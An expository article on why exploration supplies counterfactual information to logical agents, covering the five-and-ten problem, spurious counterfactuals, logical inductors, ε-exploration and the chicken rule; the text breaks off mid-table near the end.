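# Exploration as a source of counterfactual information in logical agents

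## Background: conditional expectations, logical uncertainty and the untaken action

In decision theory and machine learning, exploration means taking an action because a rule requires trying it, rather than because it looks best. Most accounts treat exploration as a way to gather information. In agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners, it also helps an agent that can predict its own behaviour estimate what its other options would bring. The usual estimate for an action averages over the cases in which the agent takes it, so the agent has no reliable estimate for an action it never takes. A rule that makes the agent take every action occasionally supplies the missing cases. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, and a good part of it appeared as forum posts rather than journal articles. Researchers later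 studied how rare the trials can be, and whether they can help an agent that fixes its whole policy before it observes anything.

### The five-and-ten problem

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, described in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of what goes wrong when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It cares only about the money, so it should take the ten. Because the agent is a deterministic program, there is exactly one bill it will take, and it can find out which if it reasons well enough about its own source code.

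A natural way to choose an action is to list the options, work out the utility each would bring, and take the one with the largest. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this leaves open how to evaluate the actions the agent doesn't take. A deterministic agent takes only one action, so the utility of any other belongs to a situation in which a deterministic part of the world does something it does not do. A decision theory has to specify how to construct that situation.

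The simplest answer is to condition on the action. Write A for the action and U for the utility, here in dollars. The conditional expectation of U, given that the agent takes action a, is

E[U | A=a] = E[U·1(A=a)] / P(A=a)

where 1(A=a) equals 1 if the agent takes a and 0 if it does not. The numerator averages utility over all cases but counts only those in which the agent takes a; the denominator corrects for how rare those cases are. The table applies the formula to the ten-dollar bill under four states of belief. In every row the agent is right about the five, whose conditional expectation is 5.

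| What the agent believes | P(A=10) | E[U·1(A=10)] | Estimate for taking the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided; the ten yields 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Almost sure to take the five; the ten yields 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Almost sure to take the five; the ten yields 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain to take the five | 0 | 0 | 0/0, undefined |

The bottom row shows the division by zero that Demski and Garrabrant describe. An agent that knows it will not take the ten has no conditional expectation for taking it.

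The two middle rows are more troublesome because the formula does yield a number there. Their expected utilities differ by one cent (5.005 dollars against 4.995). An agent that keeps taking the five receives five dollars each time, which fits both rows equally well. If the agent has the correct estimate, it prefers 10 to 5 and takes the ten, so its near-certainty of taking the five was mistaken. With the false estimate, it prefers 5 to 0 and takes the five, and the false estimate can persist because nothing that happens contradicts the agent's beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant call such estimates spurious counterfactuals. They make an action look poor, so the agent avoids it, which may remove the feedback that would have corrected the mistake.

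Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent can run into the same trouble even if it relies on proof alone, without probabilities. Their agent spends some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the five, utility is x, and if it takes the ten, utility is y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten by default. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, utility is 5, and if it takes the ten, utility is 0", and suppose that S had a proof. Given enough time, the agent would find the proof and take the five. The claim that it takes the ten would then be false, and since a false claim implies anything in classical logic, S would be true. The agent can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that if S is provable, S is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, then implies that S itself is provable.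 The agent therefore takes the five because it has a valid proof that taking the ten would yield nothing. Searching longer does not help, because the error comes from searching long enough to find this proof.

The same logical fact can also make an untaken action look too good. The LessWrong forum's reference entry *5 and 10* describes an algorithm that looks for true implications of the form "if I do X, then utility is y" and then does the X with the highest y. Such an algorithm may reason that it will never take the five, so "I take the five" is false and implies any utility at all. It then takes the five because of that implication. Whether an algorithm can make this error depends on what it can deduce about itself.

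Soares and Fallenstein grant that an agent's uncertainty about its own action is a partial remedy, because it keeps the denominator above zero. They still find it unsatisfactory because the source of the uncertainty matters. In their example, an agent is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent is damaged and would pay a good deal to have itself reset, so the best action looks bad because of what would have caused it. The probability is positive and the calculation is correct, but the result is not the value the agent needed to make its decision.

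### Uncertainty about what a program will output

We have not yet explained where the probabilities in the table come from. A deterministic agent with access to its own source code has, in one sense, all the information it needs to know its action, and standard probability theory allows no uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes two reasons someone might be unsure of a computer's output despite knowing its program. They may not have seen the input, such as the result of a coin toss. This is empirical uncertainty, which only observation can remove. They may also be unsure because the program computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π and they haven't done the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, which can be removed by thinking alone.

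The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Every mathematical truth follows from 1+1=2, so a reasoner who obeys those laws must be as sure of every digit of π as of 1+1=2. No reasoner with a finite computer can do this. An agent's own choice, like a digit of π, is the output of a program that has not finished running. Until the agent has computed its choice, it may reasonably give each action a probability between 0 and 1, so the conditional expectations exist. It needs some standard for assigning those probabilities well.

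Garrabrant and colleagues propose a market as the standard. On each day n, an algorithm sets prices between 0 and 1 for the sentences of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75 per cent. The set of prices on day n is the market state, P_n. A deductive process runs alongside the market and slowly issues theorems, which settle the bets. One example is a program that on day n has listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

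A trader is a strategy that chooses what to buy and sell based on the day and the history of prices. If the market priced "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share each day, it would only spend money until the theorem was proved, and from then on it would gain 50 cents a day. Traders can also profit from inconsistency. If arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, a trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends five dollars on a portfolio worth at least ten.

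The formal definition of exploitation covers both cases. On each day n, a trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of truth values that the theorems issued so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits, where "efficient" means that the trader can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders, keeps each within a budget, merges them into one, and searches for prices at which the merged trader has almost nothing to gain. For such prices to exist, traders must respond continuously to prices, so a trader may not switch from buying to selling at an exact threshold.

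A trader can use ordinary shares to build a bet that is called off if its condition fails. Let p be the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. The trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells p shares of ψ, which costs nothing overall. If ψ is false, all the shares are worthless and no money changes hands. If ψ is true, the trader gains 1−p when φ is true and loses p when φ is false. This is a conditional contract, and p is the market's probability for φ given ψ. If ψ is "the agent takes the ten", such contracts determine the market's estimate of what the ten would bring. They also have the weakness in the table's third row, because a trader can bet that the ten would bring nothing and lose no money as long as the agent takes the five. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a rich trader that maintains a false estimate in this way.

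When a condition has probability zero, Garrabrant and colleagues set every probability conditional on it to 1. They adopt this convention for convenience in their proofs and tell readers they can ignore it. An agent could hardly rely on it. If an action had probability zero, "utility is above 0.9" and "utility is below 0.1" would both have probability 1 given that action. With utility on a scale from 0 to 1, the conditional expectation under their definition would then be 1, whatever the action was worth.

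### What a logical inductor comes to know about the agent

Later arguments about exploration use two properties of logical inductors. First, if a sequence of sentences is easy to write down and every sentence in it is a theorem, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, however hard the sentences are to prove. If every sentence is refutable, the price tends to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. By day n, the market comes to assign a probability near 1 to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2", perhaps long before anyone could run the program that far. Second, if no efficient method can predict which sentences in a sequence are true, the price tends to the fraction that are true. For example, if distant digits of π are that hard to predict, the probability that each is a 7 tends to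 10 per cent.

Suppose a series of agents A_1, A_2, ... face the same choice between the bills, and A_n consults the market state P_n. The sentence "A_n takes the five" is short, and running the agent's program proves or refutes it. If from some point on every agent takes the five, the probability of that sentence tends to 1 and the probability of "A_n takes the ten" tends to 0. Logical uncertainty thus gives the agent a usable denominator early on, but this denominator shrinks as the market gets better at prediction. If the agents sometimes acted on digits the market could not predict, the probability of each action would stay near or above the frequency with which those digits selected it.

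The other property is introspection. A logical inductor comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current prices. For a series of sentences such as "on day n, the price of φ_n lies between 0.6 and 0.8", the market comes to assign a probability near 1 to the true ones and near 0 to the false ones, except where the price is very close to one of the limits. The market can also price self-referential sentences. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents, the price converges to 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will land on. Introspection matters here because the agent's action is a function of P_n. When its estimates for the two bills differ by a clear margin, a market that has accurate beliefs about its own prices can, roughly speaking, also predict which bill the agent will take.

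All these results hold in the limit, so they imply nothing about how good the estimates are on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor and their algorithm is impractical. They also prove that one could ruin a logical inductor's beliefs on any finite number of days and it would still be a logical inductor.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

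Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's taking it. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility when an outside intervention sets the action and everything the action does not cause stays fixed. An evidential agent needs only conditional expectations, which a logical inductor already supplies, so the evidential rule is the natural one to try first. The causal rule also needs a causal graph of the world with the agent's action as a single node. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that there is any obvious way to draw such a graph for an agent that consists of transistors and may run on several machines at once.

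The two theories recommend different actions when someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent is likely to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both receive 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other player 0. Soares and Fallenstein consider a single game between two identical deterministic programs, each of which knows that the other is identical. A causal reasoner holds the opponent's probability of cooperation fixed at some p. Cooperating then yields an expected 2p and defecting 2p+1, so the causal reasoner defects for any p. An evidential reasoner cooperates, because the two actions must match and mutual cooperation yields 2 while mutual defection yields 1. Many decision theorists defend defection even here. Soares and Fallenstein favour cooperation because it is logically impossible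 for one copy to cooperate while the other defects, and the causal calculation omits this constraint.

The evidential agent still cooperates if the opponent is only similar to it rather than an exact copy and, for example, makes the same choice nine times in ten. Cooperation then has a conditional expectation of 0.9×2 + 0.1×0 = 1.8, and defection has one of 0.9×1 + 0.1×3 = 1.2.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969, has the same structure with a single player. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the conditional expectation is 990,000 dollars for taking one box and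 11,000 dollars for taking both. An agent that reasons causally treats the contents as already fixed and takes both boxes, since together they always hold 1,000 dollars more than the opaque box alone.

These calculations use the conditional probabilities given in the story. Learning them is harder. If an agent has always cooperated with a similar opponent, it has no record of what happens when it defects, so it has no more evidence for its figure of 1.2 than an agent that always takes the five-dollar bill has for its estimate of the ten's value.

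### Two purposes of exploration

Exploration is most familiar from bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options of unknown payoff. Suppose one slot machine always pays 5, while another pays either 8 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. The second machine pays 4 on average, so an agent with only one round to play should choose the first. With two rounds, it should start with the second machine, then stay if it pays 8 and switch to the first if it pays 0. This earns an average of 4 in the first round and 6.5 in the second, for a total of 10.5, compared with 10 from playing the first machine twice. Exploration helps here because the agent can use what it learns in later rounds, so there is no reason to explore in the last round.

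An agent in this position can decide to explore by comparing expected utilities as usual, because it has a meaningful estimate for the untried machine. Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, in similar terms. AIXI stands outside its environment, treats it as a function from actions to results, and may explore because learning which function it faces is valuable. The result of an action remains defined even when AIXI expects to take a different one.

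The five-and-ten problem calls for exploration even though the bills' values are printed on them and there may be only one round. The agent needs some probability of taking the ten because its estimate of that action's value in the present decision is a ratio with that probability in the denominator. It cannot decide whether to explore by weighing expected gains and losses, since it would have to use the very estimates that are missing or unchecked. The exploration rule must therefore be separate from the comparison of actions and apply to every action, however poor it looks. The simplest such rule is ε-exploration, which reserves a small total probability ε at each decision and divides it evenly among the available actions. With ε at 2 per cent and two bills, each bill has at least a 1 per cent chance of being taken. An agent that otherwise always takes the ten then gives up five cents per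 decision on average.

When the choice recurs, the two purposes overlap, because a forced trial also produces a result that later rounds can use. The agent needs such results because a positive probability alone only moves it from the bottom row of the table to one of the two rows above, where the ten is worth either 10 or nothing. To decide between those rows, the agent has to take the ten sometimes, so that the conditional contracts on it are settled.

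## How forced trials correct false estimates of untaken actions

As long as the agent takes the five-dollar bill, no trader can lose money on a false estimate for the ten. Garrabrant used this to show that an agent that relies on a logical inductor can still settle on the five.

### A trader that never has to pay

In Garrabrant's version of the problem, utility is the value of the bill divided by ten, so the five yields 0.5 and the ten yields 1. The agent A_n reads the conditional expectation for each bill from the market state P_n. It takes the five if its estimate is strictly higher, and otherwise takes the ten. Ideally, the agents would settle on the ten as n grows, but whether they do depends on which logical inductor they use, since many different markets meet the definition.

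Garrabrant chooses a market in which one trader starts with most of the money. Each day this trader trades conditional contracts until the estimate for the five is about 0.5 and the estimate for the ten is about 0. Other traders may know what the ten is worth and buy contracts on it, but they have too little money to move the price far. The agent takes the five because its estimate is higher. The contracts on the five pay 0.5, the same price the rich trader traded them at, so it breaks even on them. The market cancels the contracts on the ten and returns everyone's stakes. The rich trader still has as much money as before, so it can do the same the next day.

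The better-informed traders also get their stakes back, but they earn nothing for being right, so they never become rich enough to set the price. The market is still a logical inductor, because no trader can exploit a false price on contracts that never settle.

This argument assumes that the deductive process works out each day's action and utility before the next day begins. If it is slower, the rich trader has money tied up in unsettled contracts. Garrabrant answers that the trader can trade only on a sparser series of days, each settled before the next one arrives. The agent then makes the mistake on those days.

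A reader commenting on Garrabrant's post asked how much we can learn about logical inductors in general from a market with one dominant, mistaken trader. Another commenter, Sam Eisenstat, replied that the dynamics of these markets are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often analyse the worst case instead. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in very capable agents, though he called that a difficult question. He also pointed out that this particular case has a solution without exploration. If the market's prices are consistent with propositional logic and give probability 1 to whatever the deductive process has already proved, the agent takes the ten, because "if the agent takes the ten, utility is 1" is easy to prove. The bills stand in for harder problems, in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what an action would bring and has to generalise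 from earlier cases.

### What each trial costs the trader

Suppose the agent now explores at random with probability ε = 0.02 in each round, divided evenly between the two bills. Over 10,000 rounds, it makes about 200 forced choices, about 100 of each bill. A market much simpler than a logical inductor is enough to show what these trials do.

A contract on the ten pays its buyer one dollar per unit of utility if the agent takes the ten, and the market refunds the price if the agent takes the five. The contract's correct price is one dollar. A rich trader with 990 dollars sells these contracts because it believes that the ten yields nothing, and better-informed traders with 10 dollars between them buy. Each side risks 1 per cent of its money per round. At a price of q dollars, the buyer risks q on each contract and the seller risks 1−q, so supply meets demand when q equals the buyers' share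 of all the money. The starting price is therefore one cent, and the buyers risk 10 cents on ten contracts while the rich trader risks 9.90 dollars.

In about 99 rounds out of 100, the agent takes the five and everyone gets a refund. When a trial forces the agent to take the ten, each contract pays a dollar, and the rich trader's 9.90 dollars go to the buyers. They then have 19.90 dollars, and the price rises to almost two cents. After k trials, the rich trader has 990 × 0.99^k dollars left and the price is 1 − 0.99^(k+1). The price first exceeds 0.5, the estimate for the five, after 68 trials, which takes about 6,800 rounds. The agent then starts to take the ten by choice, so contracts on the ten settle in almost every round. Within another thousand rounds, the rich trader has almost nothing left.

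| | Rounds 1–6,800 | Rounds 6,801–10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced trials of each bill | 68 | 32 |
| Rounds in which the agent takes the ten | 68 | 3,168 |
| Rounds in which the agent takes the five | 6,732 | 32 |
| Rich trader's loss | $490 | $500 |
| Agent's loss compared with always taking the ten | $33,660 | $160 |

Without exploration, the agent would lose 50,000 dollars over the 10,000 rounds, and the rich trader would lose nothing. If the prices had been right from the start, exploration would have cost the agent 500 dollars, since it would have taken the five about 100 times for no benefit. Most of the loss in the table occurs while the agent acts on the false estimate, before it has run enough trials to correct it.

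The length of that wait depends on how much the traders risk. If both sides staked only 0.1% per round, the price would need 683 trials to pass 0.5, and the agent would still be taking the five at round 10,000. The example also makes learning easier because the ten always pays the same. When an action's results vary, sampling error in a few trials can mislead even honest traders.

A logical inductor has no such timetable, but it does have a guarantee in the limit. Suppose the price of contracts on the ten was below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader who bought one contract on each of those days would gain at least ten cents whenever the agent took the ten and lose nothing when it took the five. If trials occurred on infinitely many of those days, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the market would not be a logical inductor.

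There must be infinitely many trials because a trader can start with any finite amount of money and absorb any finite number of losses. The forum post *density zero exploration* gives the example of an agent that explores with probability 2^−n on day n. The expected total number of trials is one, so a sufficiently rich trader can keep a good option from being tried. Exploring with a constant probability ε avoids this problem.

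The agent has to take the ten some of the time to correct the false estimate, and changing the market's beliefs without changing the agent's behaviour is not enough. A commenter on Garrabrant's post proposed giving money to traders who bet on every action, so that the market always assigned each action a probability of at least ε. Eisenstat answered that the mistaken trader would still lose nothing, because its contracts depend on what the agent does, whatever probability the market assigns to the action.

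### Exploring without a coin

The trials also have to be hard to foresee. Suppose the agent tried the ten only on every hundredth day. The rich trader could sell contracts on the other 99 days and stay out of the market on the hundredth. It would never lose money, and the agent would still consult a false estimate on those 99 days. A coin toss would prevent this, but these agents are deterministic programs, which the market predicts well.

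An agent can avoid the problem by consulting the market's prediction of its own action and doing the opposite. For example, a program might go left if P_n gives "A_n goes left" a probability below one half, and right otherwise. The market's probability for left can then settle only on one half, because the program acts against any prediction that favours one side. If the threshold is p instead, the probability converges to p, much as it would if the program went left at random with probability p.

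Garrabrant puts this device in front of the comparison of estimates. His exploring agent works through four lines and stops at the first that applies:

1. If P_n(A_n=5) is below ε, take the five.
2. If P_n(A_n=10) is below ε, take the ten.
3. If the five has the higher conditional expectation, take the five.
4. Take the ten.

In these lines ε is the threshold for each action, so a threshold of 0.01 corresponds to the total of 0.02 in the numerical example. Suppose the agent underestimates the value of taking the ten and would always choose the five unless forced to do otherwise. As the market learns this, the probability that the agent takes the ten falls. Once it drops below 0.01, the second line makes the agent take the ten. The market can't settle on a probability below 0.01, because the agent would then take the ten every time, and a trader could buy shares in "A_n takes the ten" for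 less than a cent each and collect a dollar for each. Once the estimate for the ten has recovered, the first line makes the agent take the five whenever the probability of that action drops below 0.01.

A slightly different design separates the decision to explore from the choice of action. Define a sentence S_n that is true exactly when the market gives it a probability below ε:

S_n ↔ P_n(S_n) < ε

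Gödel's diagonal lemma, the standard tool for building sentences that refer to themselves, guarantees that such a sentence exists. Whenever S_n is true, the agent explores by taking the action it least expects to take given that it is exploring. With k actions, the agent takes each one with a limiting frequency of at least ε/k. For two actions and a total ε of 0.02, this minimum is 1 per cent.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of a sentence like S_n converges to its threshold. Suppose the threshold ε is 0.02, or two cents. If the price is above three cents on infinitely many days, S_n is false on each of those days, because its price is not below two cents. A trader who sells a share each time keeps more than three cents per share and never has to pay out. If the price is instead below one cent on infinitely many days, S_n is true on those days, and a trader who buys a share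 each time makes more than 99 cents per share. Either way, some trader would make unlimited profits, which a logical inductor doesn't allow. The same argument works for any fixed distance from two cents.

Once the price is extremely close to two cents, whether S_n is true depends on which side of the threshold the price falls. Traders can't exploit this tiny difference because they must respond continuously to prices.

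### What the market can and cannot foresee

To show that the agent explores in a fraction ε of rounds, one needs more than a price near ε. One also needs a theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues that compares prices with frequencies of truth. It applies to any infinite set of days that a fast program can pick out using the date and a continuous function of the market's prices. Over the days in this set so far, the difference between the average price of the relevant sentences and the fraction of them that were true returns arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. If the difference converges, it converges to zero. Otherwise the market would have a lasting bias that a trader could profit from.

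Applied to S_n, the theorem implies that if the frequency of exploration has a limit, that limit is ε. If it has no limit, the frequency keeps returning to values near ε but may move away in between. Garrabrant therefore states his result for the exploring agent in terms of lower density, the lowest level to which a running proportion keeps returning. The result is that the lower density of taking the five is at most ε.

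Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the proportion of true sentences can vary widely even though the probabilities assigned to them are reasonable. They arrange sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a block has the same truth value, which depends on whether some very distant digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't compute these digits should give each sentence a probability of one half. Yet if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90 per cent of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the next block of 10,000 is false, the proportion drops to 10 per cent or less by sentence 11,111.

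Exploration triggered by S_n could come in runs of this kind, because the theorems don't guarantee that rounds are independent. Instead of the steady one trial per hundred rounds in the numerical example, an agent might go a very long time without a trial and then have many in succession, as long as no fast program could have picked out the runs in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result for days far enough apart. If a fast program can find out how each case ended before the next one comes up, the difference between average price and frequency tends to zero.

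Even the weaker guarantee completes the argument against the rich trader. A program can use the prices to identify the days when contracts on the ten are cheap. If there are infinitely many such days, the agent must take the ten on infinitely many of them, because otherwise the market would persistently overestimate how often the agent takes it. The rich trader therefore can't confine its false price to days without a trial.

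All of this applies only to predictors that run in time polynomial in n. S_n is an ordinary mathematical fact, and anyone who can compute P_n(S_n) precisely enough can tell whether it is below 0.02. A predictor with far more computing power than the agent can therefore predict exactly when the agent will explore. Garrabrant describes one such predictor, a second logical inductor that runs much further than the agent's own.

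### Going left and going right

The five and the ten both have fixed values, but in a variant of the problem, an agent can go left, which always wins, or right, which wins half the time. The agent compares the market's probability of winning given each direction and picks the direction with the higher probability.

Without an exploration clause, the agent may go right forever. There is a logical inductor that gives a win a probability of about one half if the agent goes right and about zero if it goes left. The agent therefore goes right and wins about half its rounds, as the market predicted. Every prediction that experience could test is correct, yet the agent wins only half as often as it could.

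The rich trader can keep the agent from going left by holding the estimated probability anywhere below one half, not just at zero. For example, it could hold the price at 40 cents. With exploration, it would still lose money, though more slowly than at a price of zero. Left always wins, so it would lose 60 cents per contract on every trial.

Two clauses placed before the comparison force the agent to try actions it would rarely take: it goes left if the probability of going left is below 0.01, and right if the probability of going right is below 0.01. The trials of left raise the estimate for left towards 1, and the agent then goes left deliberately. In the long run it goes right only when the second clause applies, about 1 per cent of the time, and so wins about 99.5 per cent of its rounds.

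The comparison of estimates can even be dropped as long as the exploration clauses stay. An agent can ask how likely it is to have gone left given that it won, and then go left with that probability. Let x be the market's probability that the agent goes left. If the market knows how often each direction wins, the probability of left given a win is

x / (x + (1−x)/2) = 2x / (1+x)

For x = 0.5 this is two thirds. An agent that copied the answer would go left more often than the market predicted, so the market could not stay at 0.5. Only x = 0 and x = 1 are fixed points. The exploration clauses exclude x = 0 and hold x just below 1, so the agent ends up behaving like the one that compares estimates. Without those clauses, always going right would also be stable, because an agent that has only gone right can only have won by going right.

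### The chicken rule

Agents that reason by proof have a similar mechanism called the chicken rule. Before comparing its options, the agent searches for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. For example, if it proved that it would not take the ten, it would take the ten and make the theorem false. As long as its proof system proves only truths, the agent therefore never finds such a proof, and the rule never forces it to act.

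The threat still blocks the argument by which Löb's theorem led a proof-based agent to take the five. In that argument, the existence of a certain proof implied that the agent would take the five. With the chicken rule, this implication holds only if the agent doesn't first find a proof that it won't take the ten, since it would then take the ten. To rule that out, the agent's proof system would have to prove its own consistency, which no consistent system of this strength can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If the agent's search has a time limit, a proof of what it will do may exist, but it is too long for the agent to find.

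*Musings on Exploration*, a forum post comparing the two kinds of agent, treats the chicken rule as implicit exploration. Garrabrant also presents ε-exploration as the rule's counterpart. The clause "if P_n(A_n=10) is below ε, take the ten" has the same form as the chicken rule, but requires a low probability instead of a proof that the agent won't take the ten. A sound proof system never triggers the chicken rule, whereas the market's probability stays near the threshold and triggers the exploration clause in a fraction of about ε of the rounds.

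A threat is enough for only one of the two agents because they learn about the ten in different ways. A proof-based agent deduces the consequences of taking the ten from the program that defines the problem, so it needs protection from misleading proofs but doesn't need to see the ten taken. A logical inductor learns from bets that settle, and a bet on the ten is won or lost only when the agent takes the ten. A commenter on Garrabrant's post recalled an earlier result that agents with a halting oracle, an imagined device that reports whether any program will stop, do not need even the threat that the chicken rule provides. He suggested that the trouble with untaken actions may come from approximating such an agent with limited resources.

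### Testing only what promises more

An agent that spreads its trials evenly will try some actions that no one has reason to recommend. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard of rationality that bases trials on promised rewards. The agent faces a series of decisions, and in each one it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a collection of hypotheses, such as all those computable within some time limit. For each decision, a hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promised reward.

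The standard has two parts. First, in the limit, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent's own estimate, the agent needs evidence to keep rejecting it. To get this evidence, the agent follows the hypothesis's recommendation in some rounds and adds up the reward minus the promise. The agent may reject the hypothesis infinitely often only if this running total falls without bound.

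The standard gives the right answer for the two bills. If reward is measured in units of 20 dollars, the five is worth 0.25 and the ten 0.5. Consider an agent that always takes the five and estimates 0.25. The hypothesis "take the ten and get 0.5" promises more than that in every round, so the agent has to test it. Every test yields exactly what the hypothesis promised, so the total stays at zero. The agent must therefore eventually stop rejecting the hypothesis, which means raising its estimate to at least 0.5. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn 0.5 on average, which requires taking the ten in nearly every round.

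The belief that sustained the mistake in Garrabrant's market has no effect here. A hypothesis that promises nothing for taking the ten never promises more than the agent's estimate, so the agent can ignore it. The agent does have to test hypotheses that are too optimistic. "Take the five and get 1" promises more than the agent can ever earn, so the agent must keep testing it forever, although the tests may become rare. Each test lowers the running total by 0.75.

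The timing of the tests must also be independent of their results, much as exploration must be hard to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that can take a known payment or bet on a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. If a hypothesis recommends the bet and promises slightly less than one half, the bet should pay at least that much on average. But this holds only if the timing of the tests is uncorrelated with the digits. If the agent tested the bet mainly when the digit was 0, it would wrongly conclude that the bet was bad.

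### Trials made by simpler agents

In the logical-inductor setting, forced trials can help even an agent that faces the choice between the bills only once, with no earlier rounds to learn from and no later ones in which to use what it learns. The agents A_1, A_2, ... can be separate programs rather than one agent at different times, and a larger n means a longer-running and better-informed market. Garrabrant describes the data from exploration as a record of what happened when simpler versions of the agent took the action.

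One commenter on *Musings on Exploration* takes this to be the main way exploration works in this setting. In the commenter's example, an agent with a brain of size 10^1000 could simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 facing the same choice and see how that agent's utility depended on the bill it took. Suppose that A_10,000 is the only agent that will ever face real bills, and that the deductive process has already worked out what all its predecessors do. If a rule forces a trial of each bill in about 1 per cent of cases, it made about 100 of those predecessors take the ten, and the bets on their results have settled. A_10,000 can rely on those results even though it has never made a choice before.

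This works only if the agent can find out how much utility the simpler agents' actions would yield. When utility is a known function of the action, as it is with the bills, the agent can compute it. If the agent doesn't know how its surroundings respond to an action, it can't find out by simulating a simpler agent and needs records of real trials. The simpler agents' problems must also resemble the current one in a way that the market can learn. The theorems cover series of problems that a fast program can write down, and they hold only in the limit, so an estimate at n = 10,000 could still be bad. If an action's value depends on how capable the agent is, results from weaker agents may be misleading until the market has learned how that value changes with n.

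An agent that learns from other agents' results must still explore. Replying to the commenter on *Musings on Exploration*, its author agreed that such an agent could learn from others' decisions sooner than it might appear, but pointed out that the standard rule still requires infinitely many trials over the whole series and so doesn't make any agent explore less. A_10,000 applies the same rule as its predecessors, so even with an excellent estimate for the ten, it has about a 1 per cent chance of having to take the five in its only decision.

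## How accurate estimates from rare trials can be

Exploration gives an action a positive probability, which immediately makes its conditional expectation defined. The agent still needs trials to estimate that expectation accurately, so if exploration rarely forces the action, the estimate improves slowly. Discussions of exploration often conflate defining the expectation with estimating it accurately.

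### Errors that only define beliefs

The trembling-hand equilibrium, a game theory concept that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975, does only the first job. Selten considered versions of a game in which every player takes every available action with at least some small probability, as if a hand sometimes slipped. He kept only the equilibria that the players can approach as the slips become ever rarer.

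Suppose the first player can stop the game, go left or go right. If she doesn't stop, the second player must respond without seeing which way she went. In an equilibrium where she always stops, the probability that she went left, given that she didn't stop, is 0/0, which is undefined. If she sometimes goes left or right by mistake, with probability 0.001 each, it is one half. If she slips left with probability 0.001 and right with probability one in a million, it is about 0.999. As the slips become rarer, this probability stays at one half if both slips remain equally likely, and tends to 1 if the probability of slipping right vanishes faster than that of slipping left.

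In Selten's theory, no one has to observe a slip, because the rules of the game already specify the payoffs for every combination of moves. But the second player's belief then depends entirely on the assumed relative probabilities of the slips, and no experience corrects it.

A similar distinction underlies a disagreement in the comments on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a forum post that proposes a test setting for decision-making agents. The agent reports what it expects from each action, then usually takes the one with the highest expected utility but occasionally explores. It receives an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore. An agent that ignores this observation can condition on every action, but if an agent learns from it that it isn't exploring, some actions have probability zero again.

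One commenter called exploration a hack and said that good decisions shouldn't require a trembling hand. The commenter wanted a theory that needs only the uncertainty an agent naturally has about its action before it finishes thinking. The post's author agreed that exploration is a hack but was happy to rely on it for now, and regarded the source of the uncertainty as a separate question from counterfactuals. Another commenter asked why, if exploration is a hack, nearly all bandit algorithms try apparently inferior options to avoid underestimating them. The reply was that bandit algorithms explore to benefit later rounds, whereas exploration in a one-shot problem serves only to make the counterfactuals well defined.

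The complaint is right that conditional expectations stay defined without a coin toss, since an agent that hasn't finished deliberating still gives each action a positive probability. But this uncertainty provides no evidence about what each action yields. An agent can be unsure which bill it will take and still believe that the ten yields nothing. The contrast with bandits is also less sharp for logical inductors, which can learn from simpler agents' trials even when the present agent chooses only once. Without exploration, the missing evidence has to come from another source, such as a proof of what the untaken action would bring.

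### Dividing by a small probability

An estimate can also be poor because the action is rare. Let p be the probability of taking action a. If the agent's estimate of E[U·1(A=a)] is wrong by δ, its conditional expectation is wrong by δ/p. The table shows how an error of one cent changes the estimate for the ten-dollar bill.

| Probability of taking the ten | Correct numerator | Effect of a one-cent error on the estimate | Largest error that still leaves the ten ahead of the five |
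|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | 2 cents | just under $2.50 |
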